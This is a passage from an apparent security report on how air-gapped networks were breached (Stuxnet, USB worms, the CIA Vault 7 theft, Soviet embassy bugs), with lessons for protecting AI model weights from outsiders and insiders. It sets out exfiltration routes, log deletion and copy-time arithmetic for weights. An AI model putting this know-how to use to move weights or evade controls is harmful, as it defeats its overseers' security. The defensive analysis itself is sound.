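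The army's rules required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and during use, but the malware was discovered only in February 2025, after a soldier in Itami, near Osaka, reported a slow computer. The discovery prompted a wider investigation of the army's removable media, according to CyberInsider.

The army published its own findings on 15 September 2026, and they differ from the first reports. Mimura (三村, 2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*, reports that a soldier had brought the USB drive in from outside, against the rules. Staff at the regional headquarters nevertheless registered it as official equipment and used it from April 2024 on several systems, including some separated from the internet. They did not carry out the virus checks required at every use. Investigators could not establish where the drive came from.

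The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself and does not steal data or contact anyone. It found no sign that the malware had spread to the connected systems or that information had leaked. That finding is hard to reconcile with Newsweek's account of an infected computer in Itami, but it is consistent with the figure of more than 50 computers, which counts every machine that staff had connected to the drives. The malware may have run on few or none of them.

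Nikkei linked the malware to a Chinese hacker group, but the army and the ministry have not confirmed any link to China. In *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, Cluley (2026) describes the drives as counterfeit, which leaves open whether a spy planted the malware or someone bought bad drives. Either way, a more capable program on the same drives would have reached the same computers.

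Japan's government responded by announcing a survey of how local governments use USB drives (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, had started its own check, which produced a rare figure for how common infected drives are. In July it announced that 47 of the more than 10,000 drives in its offices contained malware (Hayashi (林), 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知*). All of the malware was old and inactive, and it had done no damage. The final count of all drives, infected or not, was 12,357, of which 3,789 were employees' own (Okada (岡田), 2026, *三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃*). The prefecture then banned the use of personal drives.

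Malware was therefore present on roughly 0.4 percent of the drives. Even at that low rate, an isolated network that accepted 200 different drives from such a population without checking them would have about a 55 percent chance of receiving at least one with malware. The rate elsewhere could be quite different.

### Which controls would have stopped them?

Old worms and purpose-built toolkits require different controls. The table gives estimates of whether each control, properly applied, would have kept the malware from working on an isolated computer.

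| Control | Agent.btz | Japanese army | GoldenJackal (2019) and Ruby Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off autorun | Yes | Probably | No, because the user opens a disguised file |
| Scan every drive for known malware | Possibly | Yes | Probably not, because the tools were new |
| Accept only registered drives | Not if staff used them on both sides | No, because staff had registered the drive | Not if staff used them on both sides |
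| Run only approved programs | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Never bring a used drive back | No | No | No, but it would break the relay |

Scanning is cheap and would have caught the Japanese malware on the first day. The army already required it, as TSMC did for new machines, but staff skipped it in both cases. Computers could enforce the rule better than written instructions, for instance if isolated computers refused any drive that lacks a recent digital signature from the scanning station. That would also have blocked the soldier's drive, even after staff wrongly registered it.

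The strongest control against new malware is to let computers run only programs on an approved list. The program disguised as a folder in GoldenJackal's attack would then not run when someone opened it. The list has to be strict, because Ruby Jumper runs its malicious code through a genuine copy of Ruby, and a list that allowed any well-known program might not stop it. Developers would find a strict list much harder to work with than office staff would, because they write and run new programs all day.

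Both relays also depend on drives that go back and forth. An organisation could use each drive for one inward trip and then destroy it, or bring data in on discs that the isolated computer cannot write to. Destroying drives is affordable even for large imports. An AI company that brought in a petabyte on 50 drives, at an assumed $500 each, would destroy $25,000 worth of drives. An inward data diode would remove the need for drives to bring data in.

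One-way drives would not stop malware that arrives with all its instructions built in. It could gather files and hide them on a different drive that staff later use for an approved export. To prevent this, staff could take outgoing drives to a separate checking computer, copy only the approved files to a new drive, and keep the original inside. Anything hidden elsewhere on the original would stay behind, but data hidden within an approved file could still get out.

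Good records would have made the response to this malware much faster, though they would not have kept any of it out. If every computer logs the drives plugged into it, investigators can list the exposed machines within minutes, whereas Chilton waited more than a month to learn how many computers he had. Japan's army now plans to record where each drive came from and make sure staff check it for malware before every use.

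## How did Stuxnet reach a plant with no internet connection?

Stuxnet was a computer worm built to damage the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz, in Iran. People authorized to work there carried it in on infected files and drives, in most cases probably without knowing it. Once inside, it needed no instructions from its makers. Security researchers have taken the program apart, so there is good evidence of how it spread and what it was designed to do. It is much less clear who first brought it to Natanz and how much damage it did. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it together, but neither has acknowledged a role, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*.

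### The target

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, gives the fullest account of the plant's weaknesses. It explains that Iran's centrifuges were an old, unreliable design but that Iran could build them faster than they broke. When a centrifuge began to fail, a protection system closed the valves around it and the rest of the cascade kept running. Other valves released gas if the pressure rose too high.

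Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, operated the valves. A separate set controlled how fast the centrifuges' rotors spun. Controllers of this kind have no screen or keyboard, so even at an air-gapped plant, engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops that they carry from site to site.

### Two ways to break a centrifuge

The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the pressure. Someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood what it was for years. Langner describes how it worked:

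1. The worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room saw nothing wrong.
2. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out.
3. It kept the pressure-release valves shut, probably by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any reading looked normal.
4. It stopped before the damage became catastrophic.

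The higher pressure strained the rotors so that they would wear out early. Letting it rise further could have turned the gas solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attack also affected only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

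The later version, from 2009, attacked the rotors by changing their speed. It raised them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and each pass can break them.

According to Langner, this version suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory for any monitoring software to read. Many accounts wrongly say that this version, too, replayed recorded readings. Langner thinks staff could have heard the speeds change if they had taken off their ear protection.

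### How it travelled

Engineers use Siemens software called Step 7 to create project files, which hold the programs for a plant's controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, reports that the early version spread only by infecting these files. It infected project files on the computer's own disk and on any drive someone plugged in. When another engineer opened an infected file in Step 7, the worm installed itself. It used no flaws in Windows, so faster Windows updates would not have stopped it.

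The 2009 and 2010 versions could also copy themselves across a local network and, through USB drives, to computers without Step 7. These versions used several Windows flaws, four of which had no patch when researchers found them. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, published in 2011, suggests that the worm moved through an organisation's office network and then travelled on a USB drive to an isolated programming computer.

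Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 in five organisations with a presence in Iran. In one organisation, someone had plugged the same infected drive into three computers. In the fastest case, a new version infected its first computer 12 hours after the attackers finished it, which suggests that they already had a way into that organisation.

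Langner argues that the attackers chose contractors because their security was weaker than the plant's. The contractors had to bring laptops and drives to Natanz and connect them to its most important systems. They also worked for other clients, which helps explain why the worm had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, some 40 percent of them outside Iran. Langner says the worm could not have escaped from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, as a popular story claims, because the controllers held only the attack code and not the part that spreads.

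### Why it needed no live link

The attackers could not expect to reach the programming computers over the internet, so they built everything the attack needed into the worm. The worm could contact outside servers to download a newer version, but it did not need them. If a drive brought a newer version into an isolated network, infected computers there could pass it to one another.

The worm also had to recognise its target without help. McDonald and colleagues found that the early version read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors. It looked for cascades arranged as at Natanz, with 15 stages and up to 164 centrifuges, and would have done nothing on a controller at, for example, a cement works. Once it found its target, it waited for a long period of steady operation, which could take about 30 days, before closing any valves.

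Working this way had disadvantages for the attackers. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which, according to Langner, would have made the pressure attack useless. The attackers also couldn't call off the operation, because the worm had no way to remove its code from infected controllers.

The attackers also needed detailed plans of the plant before they could write the program, so they had to get information out of Natanz first. Symantec suggests that an insider or earlier malware stole the plans.

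### Who brought it to Natanz?

According to the journalists Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, recruited an Iranian engineer to help the CIA and Israel's Mossad, at their request. The engineer reportedly posed as a mechanic from a front company, supplied information for the worm's designers and later helped get the worm into the plant. The engineer either used a USB drive there or infected the computer of someone who worked there, according to SC Media's summary of the report, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*. The report relied on four unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

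In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a different account, which named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 who work for the Dutch intelligence services. One source said Van Sabben had installed a water pump that carried the worm, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". The objection is reasonable because the early version needed a Windows computer with Step 7, but someone could have delivered a pump with a laptop or a project file.

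No government has confirmed either version. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, 2024), the Dutch interior minister cited the legal duty of secrecy and would not discuss the "alleged" Dutch role. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, told de Volkskrant he could not confirm the pump story because the matter was still classified.

An older report gives some independent support for Dutch involvement. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quotes the newspaper De Telegraaf on a secret AIVD operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and on the recent recall of one of its agents. The newspaper published this almost two years before anyone discovered Stuxnet. The report makes a Dutch operation in Iran more believable, but it does not establish who the agent at Natanz was or what that person carried. Both details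 remain uncertain because accounts of them changed between 2019 and 2024.

The Dutch accounts and Symantec's account of the five organisations may both be right, because they concern different years. The agent supposedly delivered the 2007 version, and the infections that Symantec traced began in 2009. Langner thinks the attackers made the later version spread by itself because they had lost direct access to the right people's computers. The recall of an agent in 2008 would fit that explanation, but no public evidence connects the recall to the change in the software.

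### An older tool that falsified calculations

In 2026 researchers described a second sabotage program, fast16, whose code dates from August 2005. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne had found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did until years later, when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Symantec's *Fast16* then showed that the code interfered with two engineering programs, but only when they simulated high explosives detonating. Once the simulated material became as dense as uranium in an imploding bomb, fast16 began to reduce the pressure figures, which might have led engineers to conclude that a working design had failed.

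Fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same local network, so repeating the calculation on another machine would give the same false answer. Unlike the later versions of Stuxnet, it was built not to spread beyond that network. It could handle up to ten versions of the engineering software. Its makers seem to have added support for an old version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had switched back when their results looked wrong. If so, somebody was telling the attackers which software the engineers used.

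In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Zetter quotes the physicist David Albright, who considers Iran the likely target but cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. Zetter writes that the attackers had to get into air-gapped systems, but nobody has published how fast16 got in or what effect it had. Fast16 is therefore good evidence of what saboteurs could build in 2005, but not of how they crossed an air gap.

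### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

The usual figure is about 1,000 centrifuges. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) gives more than 1,000, while Bob's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gives about 2,000. Six full cascades would contain 984 centrifuges, so the lower figure is at least consistent with what the worm was designed to attack.

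These figures are inferences. International inspectors count the centrifuges at Natanz, but a falling count does not show why Iran removed machines. Langner points out that the problems in the inspectors' 2009 reports could have had another cause, and that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected. Iran's centrifuges also often broke without sabotage.

Sources also disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Dutch News writes that the sabotage brought the programme to a halt, but according to Langner, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, while the attack was well under way, and had another 5,000 in reserve. Langner estimates a setback of two years, but he also considers it indisputable that Stuxnet did not greatly reduce the amount of enriched uranium Iran produced. Both can be true only if Iran would otherwise have expanded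 production much faster, and he does not show how he arrived at two years.

### What it cost the attackers

Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months to build Stuxnet, not counting managers and testers. At $300,000 a year each, ten developers would have cost only $1.5 million. But Symantec made its staffing estimate before anyone had identified the earlier version, and the attackers had registered their first servers in November 2005, more than four years before they finished the last known version.

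Writing the program was probably a small part of the cost. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested it on a working copy of a cascade, filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would behave differently. The attackers also had to pay for spying on the plant and for getting the worm inside.

According to SecurityWeek, Hayden told one of de Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. Security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubt that it cost so much. Even $100 million would be ten times RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation, so Stuxnet probably belongs in OC5, the top class.

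A less ambitious attack could be much cheaper, because attackers who did not care about secrecy or precision would not need a copy of a uranium plant. Langner warns that Stuxnet's methods are now public and that many of them used normal features of the controllers, which a supplier cannot quickly patch.

### Lessons for AI companies

Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get sabotage code across an air gap, but it provides little evidence about whether malware could bring a terabyte of model weights back out. The later versions sent information to their makers, but only from computers that could reach the internet, and only basic details such as the computer's name, its network address and whether Step 7 was installed.

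An AI company that isolates its data centre would still risk malware arriving through contractors. Cooling and power equipment often uses industrial controllers, and the outside engineers who service it may need to connect their own laptops. The company could require these engineers to use computers that never leave the site, and check any project files they bring. These measures would have blocked Stuxnet's most obvious routes, although an infected file that looked normal might still have passed the check.

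Fast16 is a closer comparison for AI research, because a program that slightly falsified experimental results could waste months of work without breaking anything. AI developers change their software constantly, so an attack written in advance might soon stop matching its target, as Stuxnet's pressure attack would have at Natanz. Fast16's makers apparently kept up with such changes, but they needed a continuing source of information about the target.

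## What have insiders carried out of isolated networks?

Employees with legitimate access have carried far more data out of isolated networks than any publicly known malware has. The case closest to a theft of model weights happened in 2016, when a CIA programmer named Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools from a developers' network with no internet connection. He did so deliberately, unlike the troops who unknowingly spread Agent.btz on their drives. The CIA estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files.

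### Six cases since 2010

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied military reports and diplomatic cables from SIPRNet in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later said Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, though Snowden has said official counts are too high.

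Jack Teixeira maintained classified workstations at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he ran hundreds of searches that had nothing to do with his job, took documents out of the secure facility and posted images of hundreds of them on the chat platform Discord. The attorney general said Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends.

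The more recent thefts were smaller. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents on 17 October 2024, according to Fox News. The Washington Examiner's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to prison for illegally sharing 'top secret' information* (2025) reports that the documents concerned Israeli plans to attack Iran and were on social media before the end of the month. Rahman copied at least 15 documents on three occasions that year and took them out in a backpack, according to FFXnow's *Ex-CIA staffer and Vienna resident sentenced for sharing top secret information*. He was sentenced to three years and one month in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison*.

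Nathan Laatsch worked in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for insider threats. According to charges announced in May 2025, he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government and copied them out by hand at his desk. The FBI already knew about the offer and was watching him.

| Person | Network | Volume | Medium | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | SIPRNet | More than 700,000 documents | Rewritable discs | About 5 months |
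| Snowden, 2013 | NSA internal networks | Up to 1.5 million documents (disputed) | Removable media | Up to 11 months |
| Schulte, 2016 | CIA developers' network | 180 GB to 34 TB | Not publicly established | 10½ months |
| Teixeira, 2022 to 2023 | Classified workstation at an Air National Guard base | Images of hundreds of documents, plus typed text | Paper and notes | About 15 months |
| Rahman, 2024 | CIA classified systems | At least 15 documents | Printed pages | Weeks after the last theft |
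| Laatsch, 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency workstation | Several documents' worth of notes | Handwriting | FBI already watching |

As far as the public record shows, the networks' own monitoring exposed none of these people. In four cases the material appeared in public first. An online acquaintance reported Manning, and a tip led the FBI to Laatsch.

### The CIA's developers' network

Schulte's group wrote programs for spying on foreign computers. Another developer, Jeremy Weber, describes the workplace in the transcript of *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The compound had a fence and guards with military-grade weapons. Staff entered the building with a badge and a private code, usually through full-height turnstiles. The rooms that held classified information were SCIFs with combination locks.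 Everyone in the group needed a Top Secret clearance, and almost all personal electronics had to stay outside.

The group kept its work on DevLAN, a classified network separate from the CIA's main office network. According to Shadowproof, WikiLeaks called it an "isolated, high-security network", but it probably served more people than that description suggests. Emptywheel's *The Josh Schulte Trial Moves to Deliberations* (2022) quotes notes in which Schulte claimed that an intermediary network connected DevLAN to a second CIA group and that at least 400 people had access. He had an interest in widening the list of suspects, but isolated networks often do link several groups.

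Schulte's work had prepared him unusually well to steal from such a network. His branch specialised in operations where someone had physical access to the target computer, and he was the main author of Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools that used thumb drives to get data off networks with no internet connection.

### The evening of 20 April 2016

In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. He then used his administrator rights to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on. Weber noticed the change in the log files and told management, and the CIA took administrator rights away from all the developers. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one server, and nobody closed it.

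Prosecutors described what happened next at a 2022 retrial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. On 20 April, Schulte learned that the developers' software would move to a new server, which would end his remaining access. That evening he restored the system to a state saved before he lost his rights. Fourteen minutes after he began, he opened a backup dated 3 March that contained exactly the material WikiLeaks later published. One backup was enough because the network backed up all the programmers' work every day. He spent more than an hour in the system, deleted log files and put everything back as it had been.

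This comes from an opening statement, which is argument, not evidence, but the jury convicted Schulte of the theft. An earlier jury failed to agree on the main charges in 2020, and Schulte always denied them.

Nobody has publicly explained how the data left the building. Courthouse News' *Espionage retrial of accused 'Vault 7' leaker moves to jury deliberations* reports that Schulte argued that his workstation's logs showed no external device and that prosecutors never named one. The prosecution replied that he had deleted the records. A passage in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security* (2020) says the government had evidence that he put outside discs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation. It also says he took steps in early May to make sure a terabyte of data transferred properly.

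WikiLeaks made 26 releases between March and November 2017. Weber was one of about ten people who spent a week of very long days reading the first. He called the effect on the CIA's work "crippling", because the group had to stop for a long time, review operations under way and rebuild many of its tools. The Justice Department puts the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars. At sentencing, the judge said the full extent of the damage would probably never be known, according to Fortune (2024). Schulte's 40-year sentence also covers possession of child sexual abuse material.

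### What the CIA found when it investigated itself

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that DevLAN was certified and accredited and met every agency requirement at the time. The report became public in redacted form after lawyers used it as evidence in court, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, a press release from Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

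Users of the CIA's network shared administrator passwords. Schneier on Security's *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired* reports that the whole team shared them and posted them on its intranet, and that one was "123ABCdef". The network had no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Most of the hacking tools were not in separate compartments, so access to one often meant access to others.

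DevLAN also had no system for monitoring what users did, and its servers kept poor records, so the top of the CIA's estimate of how much data was taken is almost 190 times the bottom. The true figure was probably well below the top estimate of 34 terabytes. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. RAND expects size to give model weights some protection too.

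The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". Teams like Schulte's ran their own systems outside the main IT department because they wanted to work faster, and they largely policed themselves. An AI company whose researchers administer their own computing clusters could have the same problem. The CIA also admitted that it had been slow to act on earlier leaks at other agencies. Snowden's disclosures came almost three years before the theft, according to IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems*.

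### How long it takes to copy a model

A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second can copy one terabyte, the size of a one-trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, in about 33 minutes (1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 500 = 2,000 seconds). Limits on a site's outgoing bandwidth don't prevent this, because the insider carries the drive out.

At the same speed, about 1.8 terabytes an hour, Schulte could have copied 180 gigabytes, the CIA's lowest estimate, in six minutes. Copying 34 terabytes, its highest estimate, would have taken almost 19 hours, much longer than the session prosecutors described. Most portable disks in 2016 were several times slower than this.

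Model weights are too large to steal on paper. The CIA equates one terabyte with roughly 64 million pages of Microsoft Word. Someone who carried out 2,000 pages at a time in a backpack, as Rahman might have, would need about 32,000 trips to remove that much. Rahman's and Laatsch's methods would work for a model's architecture or a description of how to train it, but a thief would have to take the weights in digital form. This makes weights easier to protect from insiders than written secrets are.

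### Making it harder to carry data out

The simplest control is to disable the ports and disc drives that accept removable media. An administrator can usually reverse a software block, so it protects least against the people with the most access. Sealing or removing the ports and drives is more reliable, but a thief could still pull a disk out of a server. Weber testified that the CIA's own operations sometimes relied on someone willing to walk off with a computer.

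Exit searches might find a stolen server disk or a backpack full of documents, but they are much less likely to find a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and is smaller than a fingernail. Searching people on the way in as well would help enforce a ban on personal devices, which otherwise depends on voluntary compliance.

Two-person control means that nobody can do something sensitive alone. The draft SL5 standard forbids being alone in a secured area. That rule would have hindered Schulte, who waited until his colleagues had left, but a person across the room may not notice what is on someone else's screen. In a stronger version, the computer blocks anyone from opening a backup or restoring administrator rights until a second person approves. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Snowden's disclosures.

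Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year, or nine to ten full-time staff each working 230 eight-hour days. The two-person rule fails if they conspire, or if the second person approves every request without reading it.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them and acts. Weber caught Schulte's first offence by reading a log, but Schulte could delete many of the records of the second. Sending each entry immediately to a separate computer that the administrators could not alter would have preserved those records. An automatic alert when someone opened a full backup in the evening might have exposed the theft that night. Teixeira's superiors noticed his behaviour and twice told him to stop taking notes on intelligence or searching through it, but he kept his access and carried on.

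Encryption can make a stolen drive useless to a thief who does not have the key. A company could encrypt every stored copy of its model weights and split the key between two people, so that both parts are needed to decrypt them. The administrators who handle the backups would hold neither part. This works well for weights in storage, but a running model needs its weights in readable form, so an administrator with full control of those machines may be able to copy them without seeing the key.

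Giving fewer people access also reduces the risk. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights each year. With 2,000 people, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent. With 400 it is about 4 percent, and with 100 about 1 percent. The rate is only an assumption, but the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people. The CIA task force recommended the same approach for hacking tools, with separate compartments and strict limits on who could use each one.

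### Do the known cases exaggerate the insider threat?

Insiders may be over-represented among known thefts. An employee who leaks to the public is likely to be prosecuted by name, while a foreign agency that breaks in quietly may go undetected. Even if investigators find the break-in, the victim has good reasons to keep it secret. An AI company therefore can't work out from a list of convictions what share of thefts insiders commit.

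But the same bias also hides insider thefts. The CIA task force wrote that if Schulte had stolen the data for a foreign state and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Most of the people in the table wanted an audience or shared documents with someone who published them. An employee who sold the same files to a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to find, so the count of insider thefts could be too low even if their share of known cases is too high.

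An insider can also be working for an outside spy agency. Schulte's branch built tools for operations in which CIA officers or recruited foreigners gave the agency physical access to a computer, often by plugging in a thumb drive. If another country did this to an AI company, the thief would be an employee working for that country's government.

Past cases are useful evidence of what each kind of attacker can do. USB malware could remove a terabyte only if an unwitting person left a large enough drive connected for at least half an hour. A willing insider can bring a large enough drive and choose when to copy the data.

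## How were secure embassies bugged during the Cold War?

Soviet intelligence bugged American diplomats in Moscow by hiding devices in things the diplomats accepted from outside: a carved wooden gift, typewriters and the concrete of a new embassy. No one has shown that any of these operations needed help from an American insider. Inspectors searched for bugs each time but missed them for years, often because the Soviets knew how the inspectors would search.

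### The Great Seal

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. The carving, which had a listening device inside, later hung in the library of his Moscow residence. The device had no battery or wires, so it could work almost indefinitely.

*The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) explains how the device worked. It was a copper cylinder less than an inch across, with a nine-inch antenna and a membrane about a tenth as thick as a human hair over one end. Soviet agents aimed a strong radio beam at the room from a nearby building or van. The cylinder resonated at the beam's frequency, and the antenna sent some of the energy back out. Speech made the membrane vibrate, which changed the gap between it and a metal disc inside. This slightly retuned the cylinder, so the reflected signal grew stronger and weaker in time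 with the speech. A receiver outside turned those changes back into sound.

The Americans had good reason to suspect a bug by 1951, when one of their officers in Moscow picked up the ambassador's conversation on a radio receiver. According to NSA's *"The Thing" and I*, the officer's assistant walked around the ambassador's office, saying aloud which corner he was in, and the signal soon disappeared. Security staff later took the room apart and found nothing. They may have searched the wrong building, because the office was in the embassy and the carving that hid the bug was in the residence. Reuvers and Simons, however, place the conversation in the residence.

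Staff also scanned the carving with a metal detector in 1951 and found nothing. The carving may have been empty at the time. Its hollow was larger than the device needed, and State Department investigators suspected that the Soviets had removed an earlier, bigger bug before the inspections.

In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security officer, moved into the residence as a house guest and had his equipment brought in secretly. The ambassador, George Kennan, then dictated a fake classified memo to his secretary while Bezjian listened from the attic on a receiver that covered a wide range of frequencies. Bezjian picked up Kennan's voice and traced the signal to the carving within minutes. Earlier inspectors had given the listeners a chance to turn off their beam, which left no signal to find.

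Reuvers and Simons say the device operated for seven years, but NSA reports an official estimate that the Soviets installed it shortly before a new ambassador arrived in 1949. The CIA says it is difficult to determine how much information the Soviets obtained.

### Project GUNMAN

In January 1983 French intelligence found a bug in a teleprinter, a machine for sending typed messages, at France's embassy in Moscow, according to Crypto Museum. American analysts examined the bug and concluded that the Soviets had probably bugged the US embassy's equipment too. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) is an official history of the search that followed, Project GUNMAN.

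The NSA decided to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and inspect the old machines in the United States, because the laboratories there were better and the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. Embassy staff were told only that they were getting an upgrade. About 10 tons of new equipment went in and 11 tons of old equipment came out. Most of it had to be carried by hand because the Soviets cut the power to the lift after the first day.

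On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. The NSA had already used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film. Inspectors eventually found implants in 16 typewriters, 13 from the embassy in Moscow and three from the consulate in Leningrad. They worked as follows:

1. A Selectric prints with a ball covered in characters. When a typist pressed a key, metal arms moved to turn and tilt the ball into position.
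2. The Soviets had replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip.
3. Sensors hidden in a metal bar along the machine detected which arms moved, and converted the movement into a four-bit code.
4. After storing eight characters, the implant sent them to a nearby listening post in a short burst of radio.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the Soviets had to work out some of the text by judging which letters were most likely. The implant also could not detect spaces or hyphens. But it captured each document before anyone encrypted it, so the embassy's encryption gave no protection. Many NSA staff had expected to find bugs in the encryption machines instead.

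Maneki estimates that the operation lasted about eight years, counting from October 1976, when the first bugged typewriter was shipped to Moscow. Most of the machines were in use for much less time, since nine of the 13 in Moscow arrived in 1982 or 1984.

An inspector examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978, after colleagues found an unexplained antenna in a chimney. He assumed that any bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the motor and a few electrical parts. Maneki says he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries. But by her own dates, a typewriter with a mains-powered bug had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so he may have missed that bug or never examined that typewriter.

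Searches for radio signals failed too. Some of the American equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect such short bursts. The Soviets transmitted in the same band as their television stations, and could switch the implants off when inspectors were nearby. X-rays worked because they can reveal a bug that is switched off, provided the inspector looks in the right place.

The Soviets probably installed the implants while their customs officials had the typewriters. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour. Nobody could establish which secrets leaked, because the State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years and the FBI could not find out who had used the machines. The Soviets distrusted electric typewriters themselves and banned their own staff from typing secrets on them.

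### The new embassy in Moscow

In 1972 the United States agreed to use Soviet workers and materials for a new embassy in Moscow. *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by a senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, gives the State Department's reasons: Soviet workers might be cheaper, they had built every other foreign embassy in the city, and if Americans built in Moscow, the Soviets could bring their own workers to Washington.

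The Soviets were much more careful with their new embassy in Washington. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two building sites:

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Parts cast elsewhere by Soviet workers, without American supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 people watching 100 workers | 20 to 30 people watching 600 to 800 workers |
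| Building plans | Rooms marked only "office area" | Almost every office identified by name |
| Materials | Inspected before use, with work often stopped over doubts | Less thorough checks, with priority given to the schedule |
| Site security | Badges, cameras and a tight perimeter | Cameras and sensors soon disabled by "mishaps" |

Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, warned in 1980 that the Soviets planned to fill the building with bugs, and American intelligence found confirmation in 1982. But work continued until August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. American agencies had believed they could find and neutralise any bugs.

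American inspectors found many bugs in the new US embassy in Moscow, but could not be sure they had found them all. Workers had altered steel reinforcing bars to act as transmitters, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). They had also mixed loose electronic parts, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. Some bugs were embedded in load-bearing parts of the building, and *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) reports that engineers began to worry that removing more of them would weaken it.

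In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, what he said were the plans for the bugs. Strauss replied that people would suspect the KGB of keeping a quarter of them back.

### Fifteen years and $370 million

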